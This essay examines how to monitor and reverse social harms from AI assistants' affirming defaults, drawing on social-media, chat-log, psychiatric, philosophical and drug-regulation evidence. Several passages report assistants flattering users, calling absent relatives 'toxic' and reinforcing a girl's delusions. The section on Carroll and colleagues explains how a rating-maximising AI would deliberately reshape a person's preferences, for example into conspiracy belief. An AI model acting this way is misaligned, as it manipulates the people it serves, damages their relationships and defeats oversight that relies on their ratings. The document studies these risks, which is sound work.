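The estimated effect was 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a two-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%, and to 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, which is consistent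 with Facebook leading students to compare their social lives unfavourably with other people's.

The survey did not record whether students used Facebook, so it could not support an ordinary comparison of users and non-users. That matters little here because the estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined but whose friends did. About 85% of students had joined by September 2005. If the whole effect had fallen on the other 15%, it would have had to be 0.57 standard deviations for each of them, which is implausible. An earlier experiment that paid people to leave Facebook also found an effect on depression of a similar size, so most of the harm probably came from students' own use.

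Dean Eckles, a researcher who once worked for Facebook, respects the study but doubts its main assumption. Eckles (2023) points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* that Facebook started with Harvard and other elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Before Facebook existed, students in the first group already had worse mental health, and the gap was about as large as the estimated effect. When groups start so far apart, it is hard to believe that they would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Suppose 30% of students at the early colleges and 20% at the late ones are in poor mental health, and both figures rise by a tenth for some unrelated reason, to 33% and 22%. Difference-in-differences would then give an estimated effect of one percentage point, even though Facebook had no effect.

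The study's result depends on including those dissimilar groups. Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant (its 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.14), though the drop could be due to chance. The estimate also loses significance without the last group. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin replied that leaving out the first group would be expected to lower the estimate, since its students had a higher risk of mental illness and had Facebook for longest. Eckles answered that this affects the size of the average effect, while he was questioning whether there is any effect at all. He added that a higher baseline risk is another reason to doubt that the groups would have followed parallel trends without Facebook.

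The study has some defences against this. The groups showed no clear difference in trend before Facebook arrived, although Eckles notes that those estimates are imprecise. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college in the same survey wave who had had Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing Harvard with community colleges. Students with longer exposure again had worse mental health. In a related analysis, five semesters of Facebook raised the chance of a depression diagnosis by around 32%. On balance, the study is good evidence that Facebook caused a harm, though the size is uncertain and the study covers only a simple early version of the site without a news feed.

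The older way of estimating such effects can understate harms that grow over time, because it partly compares colleges that are just getting Facebook with colleges that already have it. If the harm is growing, the colleges that already have Facebook are getting worse too, which hides part of the effect. In this study, the older method showed a flat effect after Facebook's arrival, while newer methods that avoid those comparisons showed a growing one. But the newer methods could follow the effect for only two semesters beyond the one in which Facebook arrived, because by then no college was left without it.

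The paper appeared 18 years after Facebook began, and it was possible only because researchers had been asking students the same questions since 2000 for other reasons. A study of family estrangement would need a similar survey that began before AI assistants became common, as well as places that got the assistants at different times. Such places are hard to find because ChatGPT became available in most of the world on a single day in November 2022.

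### Updates, ideas and words

Without staggered arrival dates to compare, researchers have used model updates instead. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used them in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* to test whether AI narrows the range of people's ideas. They suspect a feedback loop in which models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people with added authority, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced.

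Their mathematical model shows how this could entrench a mistake. The man tells the assistant that his sister is unfair, and it agrees. He treats the agreement as a second opinion, although it is largely his own opinion coming back to him, and so he counts the same evidence twice. Now let an AI learn from N − 1 people who all consult it. It gives each person's belief a weight λ₁ compared with its own evidence, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. The group becomes permanently confident of something false if

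(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 exceed the threshold. Below it, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Taken literally, any assistant with hundreds of millions of users would exceed the threshold unless the weights were tiny, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to an opinion pooled from a larger group. The model also leaves out people checking facts and talking to each other. In a simulation with 100 artificial agents and an artificial authority, opinions on four topics drifted towards one extreme or the other. Copies of one small language model played all the parts, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

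For real evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree with specific concepts under broader headings, and concentrated on the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is

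D = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and S is the number under the smallest heading that covers two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair falls under a heading with a thousand, D is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. If only the top of the tree covers each pair, D is 1.

Over the year, value-laden diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo, so there was no general decline. There is better evidence that model updates affected diversity. The website switched to a newer version of a model on three dates for which there are enough data, and the slope of the trend in diversity decreased each time. The analysis assumes that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in slope at a switch suggests an effect of the update. Five alternative measures of diversity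 broadly agreed for two of the switches, but only one showed a statistically significant fall for the third.

Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the bends weren't just caused by different people arriving. All six measures fell after updates, but only two fell significantly, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the measures fall.

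The study shows a change in what people wrote about, and gives moderate evidence that updates caused it. Even if updates did cause the change, that would not establish the feedback loop, because a new version also differs in what it does well and what it refuses, which may lead people to bring it different subjects. An update trained on no new human data would be a useful comparison. A narrower range of subjects is also not a harm in itself. The study measured the topics of people's messages, and two people can write about the same topic while holding opposite views.

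Yakura and colleagues (2024) examined transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words characteristic of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. ChatGPT is a fairly convincing cause, since few other events in late 2022 would have promoted that word, although some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. The change is harmless, but it illustrates ambient exposure. Someone who picks up "delve" from a colleague's talk has adopted ChatGPT's wording without ever using ChatGPT, and a researcher would record them as a non-user.

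The strongest causal evidence on opinions comes from experiments. Parikh and colleagues cite one in which people who wrote with a biased model moved towards its view, and another in which biased search suggestions shifted voting preferences. Like the randomised studies of sycophancy, these measured people soon after a brief exposure. Nobody has yet shown that an assistant has changed the opinions of a whole population, and calling such a change a harm would require a further argument about which opinions are worse.

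### Conversation logs

Developers have records of far more conversations than WildChat contains, and some have begun to search them for signs of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used a tool that has a model read and summarise the conversations so that researchers don't have to.

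They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, where a conversation might lead a user to believe something false, hand a moral judgment to the AI, or let the AI make a decision that should reflect the user's own values. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and some closely resembled the running example. The assistant called people who weren't in the conversation "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship. It also wrote complete messages that users apparently sent word for word.

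A rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is severe and everyone has 200 conversations a year. If the severe ones fall at random, about 18% of users have at least one in a year (1 − 0.999^200). If they all occur in a group for whom 1 in 10 conversations is severe, only 1% of users are affected, but each has about 20 a year. The second pattern would be more worrying for a harm that builds up through repetition. Sharma and colleagues could not tell the two apart because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk to users' mental health often develops over days or weeks, which studying single conversations could miss.

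Sharma and colleagues also traced the trend from late 2024 to late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. Moderate or severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They don't attribute the increase to those models, because the kind of people who send ratings may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more and so brought it more personal problems. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the experimental finding that people like an assistant that takes their side.

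OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is roughly 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German university hospital, cites OpenAI data in which over a million users show signs of severe mental distress.

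Estimates of anything this rare are sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. If the true share were 0.05%, and the detection method caught all of those people but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest, the estimate would be 0.15%, and two-thirds of the people flagged would be mistakes. The figure also covers only one point in time, so it does not show whether the share has changed. It does not establish cause either, because people who are lonely for other reasons may become attached to ChatGPT, and some of them may be better off for it.

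The main limitation of all these analyses is that a log ends when the conversation ends. The man's log contains his account of the quarrel and the assistant's verdict on his sister, but not whether he rang her the next day. Sharma and colleagues found a few outcomes because some users returned to the same conversation to say they regretted sending a message the AI had drafted. One wrote, "it wasn't me". But a man who never mentions his sister again may have made up with her, lost touch with her or moved to another assistant. Because the logs show so few outcomes, the study reports mostly the potential for harm.

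Linking a user's conversations over several years would help somewhat. An analyst could see whether his descriptions of his sister became more hostile, and compare any change with that among users whose assistant had stayed neutral. But the analyst would not learn how well he handles quarrels he never describes, and would still know his sister only through his words. The developer would also decide whether to do this work. Parikh and colleagues contrast this with drugs and pollution, where compulsory reporting gives outside researchers data that the companies don't control.

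### Psychiatric records

Medical records can show harm that appears after a chat log ends. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard of Aarhus University in Denmark searched the notes of a large psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". The service had about 54,000 patients with diagnosed mental illnesses, according to Futurism. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsened delusions, in 11 patients, according to PsyPost.

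Thirty-eight of 54,000 patients is about 1 in 1,400, but the risk among chatbot users is unknown because nobody knows how many of the patients used one. If a quarter did, it would be about 1 in 360 users, and if only 5% did, about 1 in 70. The true risk could be higher, since a note exists only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician thought it worth writing down. It could also be lower, because delusions often get worse without chatbot use, and patients who are becoming ill may use chatbots more.

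Aarhus University's *New research* says that the number of notes describing possible harm rose over time and that the recorded cases are only a small part of the total. Growing use or publicity alone could have caused the rise. Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might reinforce delusions, and he now advises people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious. That seems sensible, since these patients lose little by being cautious. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far doesn't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The Danish study clearly documents harm to patients but leaves the cause open, which is almost the reverse of the findings on "delve".

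A case from London shows how much can be missing from a clinic's records. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of confusion and sleeplessness. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot from the previous three months, in which it had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Only the parents connected the messages, which the developer also had, with the hospital's diagnosis. The messages still don't show whether the chatbot helped to cause the illness or went along with ideas that the illness had produced.

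One remedy is for clinics to ask every patient about chatbot use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, another case report, recommends asking which models a patient uses, how often and for what, and how this affects their work and relationships. If clinics also asked patients who are doing well, they would learn how many people use chatbots without being harmed. The man in the running example would probably still be missing from their records, because losing touch with a sister is not an illness. A general survey that asks people every year which relatives they speak to is more likely to record his case, and his sister could answer it too.

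## When a norm changes what people count as harm

A yearly survey could record that a man and his sister no longer speak, but someone would still have to decide whether that is a harm. If researchers ask the man, he may say he is glad, but that may be because an AI assistant that took his side in every quarrel also taught him that he owes a difficult relative nothing.

Drug monitoring rarely has to deal with changes in what patients count as harm. Patients with liver failure caused by a drug still see yellow skin as a sign of illness, and a blood test gives the same result whatever they believe. A norm, however, can change whether people see a loss of independence or candour as harmful. Someone who thinks it sensible to consult an assistant before every awkward conversation will not call this a loss of independence, and a family that has stopped valuing frankness will not see its absence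 as a harm.

### How reports can fall while harm grows

Monitoring depends on people to judge which events are harms, and an adopted norm can change the values they judge by. Reports of a harm may therefore fall while the harm grows:

reports = cases × share of people affected who count it as a harm × share of those who report it

In the earlier example, one estranged user in 1,000 sent a report, so 10,000 extra estrangements raised the number of reports from 100 to 110. Suppose half of the estranged users think the estrangement is a harm, and one in 500 of those reports it. If the share who see a harm drops from 50% to 40%, reports fall from 110 to 88. At any share below about 45%, there are fewer than the original 100 reports, even though there are more estrangements.

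This is worse than ordinary under-reporting because the exposure itself causes it. Disproportionality statistics would not correct for it, because users would report one particular harm less often. Family rifts could then make up a smaller share of reports about the assistant than of reports about its competitors, and the assistant would appear to protect families.

The argument shows only that this could happen. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people became more convinced that they were right about one quarrel. A change in values would also affect how they judged quarrels they never discussed with an AI, but the experiments did not test for that.

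A milder version of the problem occurs in medicine when patients rate themselves on questionnaires. Researchers call it response shift, a change in what a person's answers mean. According to *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, people may adopt a new internal standard, change their minds about which parts of life matter most, or redefine the thing they are rating. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes the 1979 education study by Howard and colleagues that introduced the term. After a course meant to reduce dogmatism, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, yet in interviews they said the course had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants' standards had changed. An affirming assistant could instead lower a person's standards, so that a man who listens to his sister less still rates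 himself as fair as ever.

It is hard to predict which way a change in people's standards will bias their self-ratings. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* cites a trial with 155 patients in which changed standards hid part of their improvement, more so after psychotherapy than after antidepressants. In another study, of 320 adolescents, the change made symptoms look milder than they were. What the assistant provides is closer to psychotherapy than to a tablet, so self-ratings of its effects may be especially unreliable.

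### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers discussed this problem long before AI assistants existed. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. *Sour grapes*, by the philosopher Jon Elster, uses the fable to criticize utilitarian theories that judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from a fox who no longer wants them does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he means an unconscious process that eases the pain of wanting something out of reach.

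This applies to the man only after he and his sister become estranged, because the assistant never made her unavailable to him. Once she stops answering his calls, deciding that she was never much of a sister hurts less than missing her. Estrangement would therefore reduce complaints about estrangement even if the assistant had not changed his values.

The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have lived with hardship for so long that it seems normal. Sen (2002), in *Health*, contrasts an "internal" view of health, based on the patient's own perceptions, with the "external" view of doctors, and warns that reported illness can be extremely misleading. In his comparison of two Indian states, people in Kerala lived much longer than people in Bihar but reported far more illness. Many people in Bihar could not read and had little access to medical care, so they may have thought of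 some illnesses as an ordinary part of life.

Srinivasan and colleagues question this reading. Another possible explanation is that people who live longer have more time to develop chronic illnesses, and the two explanations could both be true. *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India* found that reported illness doubled between 1995 and 2014, while Indians' life expectancy rose. Someone who monitored the country's health only through such reports would have thought it was getting much worse.

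The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) takes the argument further in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*. Because deprivation can teach people to expect little, she wants governments to look at what people are able to do, including whether they can live safely and form relationships. On this view, the man may have lost nothing, since he could still ring his sister if he wanted to, but a teenager who never learns to settle a quarrel has lost an ability, even if she does not mind.

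Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* replies that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. Someone who gives up on an impossible career and comes to love another one has adapted sensibly. Bruckner judges whether an adaptation is good or bad from the person's own point of view, but this is less useful when the norm may have changed that point of view.

### Value capture

A person's values can also change without any hardship. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes two friends on a European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not reached their daily Fitbit step counts. In value capture, a person whose values are subtle or still developing encounters a simplified version of them, which then takes over their decisions unaltered. Nguyen thinks the person loses something even if they consent, because adopting a ready-made value skips the usual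 process of adjusting it as they find out how well it suits their life.

It is debatable whether the affirming assistant captures anyone's values. It gives no score, and it adapts to each user, whereas a Fitbit counts everyone's steps in the same way. However, *Value Capture in Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) quotes a more recent definition from Nguyen in which the simplified version of a value is only "typically" a number, so it could also be a phrase. If the assistant tells thousands of users to cut off anyone who drains them, and they follow this advice without adapting it, they have all adopted the same ready-made rule.

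Nguyen also describes "application capture", in which people state their values as they always have but apply them differently. This would be harder to detect. An academic may still say she cares about truth while judging her articles by their citation counts. The man could tell every survey that he values family loyalty, although he now thinks a loyal sister never criticises him. Researchers would learn more by showing people the same written quarrel every year and asking who should apologise. If the answers change, people's standards probably have too.

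### Earlier and later selves

If the man's values have changed, a monitor must decide how much weight to give his earlier and later opinions. Philosophers have discussed this mostly when writing about decisions such as whether to become a parent. Edna Ullmann-Margalit called these "big decisions", and L. A. Paul calls the experiences they lead to "personally transformative". Someone who does not much want a child may come to value the child above almost everything else.

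In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Richard Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self making decisions for the group. In his view, future selves deserve some weight because they live with the result, and past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

Suppose the man would have rated losing touch with his sister at −8 before he used the assistant, and rates it at +2 three years later. If the earlier opinion gets a weight of w and the later one gets the rest, the combined value is

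−8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 10w

The estrangement counts as a loss if the weight w is above 0.2. Pettigrew does not say exactly what the weights should be, so two reasonable people could reach opposite verdicts. The earlier self has a claim here, because he may have spent years keeping the peace with his sister.

Unlike a prospective parent, who knows that a child may change her values, the man only wanted advice about a quarrel. And the company that chose the default benefits if he later becomes easier to please.

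### AI systems that influence their judges

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this last problem mathematically. The usual models of AI training score the system's actions with one fixed reward function. In this paper's model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI can change. For example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but it changes his mind, so he rates each later one at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of his ratings and plans at least three steps ahead, it will convert him, because the total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 is more than it would get by leaving him alone.

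They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can get a higher average rating in the long run by changing the person than by leaving them as they are, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them. This is a problem for OpenAI's promise, after the April 2025 update, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, because that measure would reward flattery that changed what satisfied them. Planning less far ahead doesn't fully solve the problem, because a short-sighted system may show people clickbait and lose their trust later.

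Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's values should count. Each one either can encourage undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI may be able to do very little. The table pairs five of them with similar ways of monitoring a norm.

| Whose values count | Similar way of monitoring | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | Asking users every year how satisfied they are | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
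| Their final values | Asking users at the end to look back | Allows any influence that people end up approving of |
| Their initial values | Judging by outcomes chosen before release | Can lock in early values, including mistaken ones |
| The values they would have had without the AI | Asking people who have not used it | Gives up on the AI helping people to improve their values |
| All the values they could come to have | Accepting a norm only if every possible self prefers it to having no AI | May permit only doing nothing |

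Later papers differ on how to proceed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if an AI only has to satisfy the preferences people express, nobody can tell whether it respects those preferences or has shaped them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, lawfulness and competence that applies whatever people prefer. This would help with part of the running example, because the assistant has heard only the man's account and claims more than it knows when it says that his sister has been unfair. A monitor can object to that without deciding whether estrangement is bad. But "your anger makes sense" could pass the same test, and thousands of such replies might have the same effect as calling the sister unfair.

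### Four remedies

Before release, the developer could choose which outcomes to record, such as how often users speak to their siblings and whether they apologise within a week of a quarrel, and publish what change would count as a warning. Users who later came to see apologies as weakness could not change that definition. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* notes that such shifts are particularly relevant to questions that ask people to rate an experience against an internal standard, so counting phone calls should be safer than asking users to rate how close they feel.

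The strongest objection is that moral improvement also changes people's standards, so tracking a fixed outcome can make progress look like damage. For example, California's no-fault divorce law took effect in 1970, and many other states soon let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The US divorce rate, which was already rising, roughly doubled between 1965 and 1980. An official who had chosen divorce in 1960 as the measure of harm to families would have seen these figures as disastrous.

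In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2006) compared states that changed their laws at different times and estimated that the reforms reduced women's suicides by 8% to 16% and domestic violence by about 30%. Like the Facebook study, their method assumes that the states would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and it does not show whether the children were better off. But at least part of what the official recorded as damage was probably women escaping violent husbands, or gaining more power within their marriages because they could leave.

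Estrangement is ambiguous in the same way. If the sister had been cruel to the man for thirty years, an assistant that helped him leave may have done him good. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry that training a model toward a fixed target could tie people to values that are becoming obsolete. A fixed outcome measure does less damage if it only triggers an investigation than if the developer trains the model to improve it.

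The suicide figures suggest that using several indicators based on different values would partly solve this problem. Besides counting contact with relatives, researchers could ask people whether they feel safe at home, test whether they can settle a staged dispute without help, and ask their relatives whether frank conversation with them is still possible. If contact falls and people feel safer, some of them may be leaving cruel relatives. The change is much harder to call progress if people feel no safer and also get worse at settling disputes.

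More indicators also produce more false alarms, and a published indicator can capture people's values too. Nguyen cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, which came with a long report calling the ranking a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to raise their rank. A developer that knew how a monitor counted contact with relatives could raise the count by having its assistant remind users to send their sisters a birthday message.

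Researchers could also ask people who have not been exposed to the norm. This is close to Sen's external view, and such people can notice a change that users take for granted. But they are hard to find once the norm has spread beyond users, and they may have disagreed with users all along. Researchers could instead ask a large panel today to judge a set of written quarrels, then compare its answers with those of later panels. This would show how far opinion had moved but not which panel was right, since an earlier panel can also be wrong. For example, a panel from 1960 might well have told a woman to go back to her violent husband.

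The last remedy is to ask the same person before and after. On the day the man first uses the assistant, researchers could ask him how he would feel if he and his sister were no longer speaking in three years. If he says it would be terrible, and still thinks so when it happens, the estrangement is a harm by both standards. If he dreads it beforehand but welcomes it afterwards, he may have learned something about his sister or only absorbed the assistant's view of her.

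Howard and colleagues proposed the then-test to separate a real change from a change of standards. After the course, people rate themselves both as they are now and as they were before it, presumably using the same standard for both. Suppose the man rated his patience with his sister at 6 out of 10 at the start and again three years later. If he now rates his earlier patience at 8, the then-test shows a fall of 2 points, although the original ratings showed no change.

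Memory may distort the result, though, and the test relies on the later standard, which is the one in doubt. The man might instead decide that he used to be a doormat. *Response shifting* describes a study in which 14 of 65 patients showed signs of a changed standard when they explained their answers. Eleven said some of their later answers made their original symptoms look milder than their first answers had, and six said the reverse, including three who said both.

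Researchers would probably learn more by showing the man his original answer and asking what changed his mind. He might mention something his sister did, or only repeat the assistant's phrases. They could also tell him that the assistant took the side of nearly everyone who described a quarrel to it. If he still welcomes the estrangement after thinking about that, there is less reason to believe the assistant misled him, although he might also welcome it because he has fully absorbed the norm.

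### Leaving the evaluation to others

A defender of monitoring could reply that monitors do not have to decide what counts as harm. They could report that fewer siblings speak to each other and that more of those who have stopped say they are glad, and leave the evaluation to a separate, open process. An expert on sequential tests has no special authority on what siblings owe each other. Drug regulators already separate these tasks to some extent, since the analysts who find a signal do not decide alone whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

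This is a sensible way to divide the work, but monitoring is still not neutral. Researchers cannot measure everything, so they must decide in advance which changes might matter. If they have already absorbed the norm, they may never think to ask about apologies. Their wording can also bias the answers, because "estranged from a relative" and "set a boundary with a relative" can describe the same event. "Has not spoken to a sibling for a year" avoids most of that bias.

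The people in the open process will also have used AI assistants. If most of them have come to think that nobody should have to put up with a critical sister, a public hearing may just confirm that view. The organisers could invite people who are likely to disagree, such as users' relatives, family therapists and members of communities that use AI very little. They would not need a veto, since moral reformers also begin as a minority that most people think is mistaken.

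The process should also allow decisions to be reopened. Researchers could keep the original questions, the written quarrels and each person's answers so that people with different values could later reassess the same changes, much as Braghieri and colleagues reused an older student survey. A record of only the verdict "no harm found" would not allow this.

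## From warning to reversal

Suppose people agree that more family rifts would be a harm, and an early warning suggests that an assistant's affirming default is causing them. Researchers must then confirm the link, somebody must decide how to respond, and the developer must undo the norm, which keeps reaching new people in the meantime.

### Harm done before the proof arrives

Suppose that 10% of people fall out seriously with a relative or close friend within two years, and that the affirming default raises this to 11%. (This outcome is broader than estrangement, and so more common.) These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that:

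- everyone who meets the default has an extra risk of one percentage point over the next two years
- withdrawing the default does not help people who have already met it
- researchers assign the default at random, nobody leaves the study, and people report their quarrels accurately
- one person's assistant does not affect anyone else

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

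n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / (0.11 − 0.10)²

or about 14,700 people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

The last assumption is false for a norm that also affects users' relatives, so researchers might assign whole communities instead of individuals. Suppose each community has 500 people and the intra-community correlation is 0.01, meaning that 1% of the variation in the outcome lies between communities. People in the same community then provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (500 − 1) × 0.01, or 5.99, to about 88,000 people per group in 177 communities. Larger communities would reduce the number of communities needed only slightly, to about 150 per group with 5,000 people in each.

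The study would take two years regardless of how many people the release reached. It would cause about 147 extra falling-outs if researchers assigned individuals, and about 880 if they assigned communities. By the end of those two years, a release to 1 million people would cause 10,000 extra falling-outs, and a release to 100 million would cause 1 million.

Releasing the default in stages reduces the total number of excess cases only if the stages are long compared with the latency. The table gives the excess cases that eventually occur, assuming that researchers follow the first million users until the harm has fully appeared and that the developer withdraws the default a month later.

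| Release | Harm appears within 3 months | Harm appears within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people at once | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 million people, doubling every month up to 100 million | 160,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 million people, then nobody else until the result | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Doubling the rollout each month prevents most of the quick harm, because only 16 million people have the default when the developer withdraws it, but it doesn't prevent any of the slow harm, because everyone has the default by the seventh month.

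A bigger study can sometimes give an earlier answer. Suppose the extra cases appear evenly over the two years and stop when the developer withdraws the default. After six months the rates would be 2.5% and 2.75%, and about 64,000 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. A developer that had released the default to 100 million people at once could withdraw it after seven months, with about 290,000 excess cases instead of a million. This works only if the extra cases start early, unlike the breast cancers in the hormone trial.

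### How long drug regulators take

Allowing one month for the decision was generous. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked up when each medicine went on sale, when someone first published a report of the reaction that led to its withdrawal, and when a country first withdrew it. Almost all the withdrawals were between 1953 and 2013.

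| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

First reports of harm came sooner for newer drugs, but the time from report to withdrawal did not fall consistently among drugs launched after 1960. The improvement in first reports is also partly due to how drugs entered the data. A drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, so recent drugs that took longer to be withdrawn are missing.

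A delay of several years is not always a failure. The first report stands out after a withdrawal, but at the time it was one suspicion among thousands, and a study of withdrawn drugs leaves out those that stayed on the market despite similar suspicions. Regulators also do little to find out whether such suspicions are correct. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) cites a follow-up of 63 suspected reactions that medical journals described in 1997. Nobody had evaluated 52 of them further. Of the 81 drugs in the paper that were launched after 1950 and withdrawn after deaths, 38% left the market within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years.

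For 71% of the 462 medicines, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports. Randomised trials were the best evidence for only 6%. The case-report share fell to 35% among drugs launched since 2000, though there were only 26 of these. Liver damage and immune reactions were the two most common reasons for withdrawal. A slow rise in family rifts would produce few convincing case reports, so three years is probably too low an estimate of how long a decision about the affirming default would take.

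These figures also cover only the period until the first country acted. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. The first recorded death linked to the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it with a changed label.

### Responses short of withdrawal

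Regulators have milder options than withdrawal. They can change the label, order another study, write to doctors, or add a contraindication, which tells doctors not to give the drug to certain patients. When troglitazone, a diabetes drug, caused fatal liver damage, it came off the market in Britain, while American regulators at first asked doctors to test patients' livers more often. Milder responses need less evidence because they do less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

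| Response to a drug | Counterpart for the affirming default |
|---|---|
| New entry on the label | A notice to users that the assistant tends to take their side |
| Letter to doctors | A letter to family therapists and school counsellors |
| Contraindication | Switching the default off for family conflicts, or for teenagers |
| Suspension of the licence | Returning to an earlier version while researchers investigate |
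| Permanent withdrawal | Removing the default from all later versions |

OpenAI has already tried something like a contraindication. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found many complaints about such switches among users who wanted to keep GPT-4o. A notice would have left the choice to users, but those most attached to a model may be the least likely to act on it.

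Whether a warning leads to a reversal also depends on who decides. Lexchin reports that one drug agency gives approvals more than three times the money and staff it gives to safety. At another, the office that approves drugs ranks above the one that monitors them afterwards, so its opinion carries more weight when new evidence appears. Its officials may be slow to conclude that they made a mistake. Manufacturers have a more obvious conflict of interest. When the slimming drug dexfenfluramine turned out to damage heart valves, many of its maker's reports listed the valve damage second, after a lung condition that regulators already knew about, possibly to make the new problem less conspicuous.

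Some American critics want an independent group to review the evidence after approval, while others would rather strengthen the FDA's own monitoring. The approving office knows the drug's benefits, and an office responsible only for harms might withdraw drugs that patients need. A sensible compromise would give the safety office the same rank as the approving office and let it publish its view when they disagree.

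An AI developer usually combines these roles, and it may lose users if it makes the assistant less agreeable. Even an honest team in that position would find it easy to delay the change by asking for another study.

### The contraceptive pill scare of 1995

Acting quickly can also cause harm. On 19 October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, containing gestodene or desogestrel, carried about twice the risk of blood clots in the veins that older pills did. About 1.5 million women were taking the seven brands, according to The Independent. The official advice was to switch to another brand, but some women stopped taking the pill altogether.

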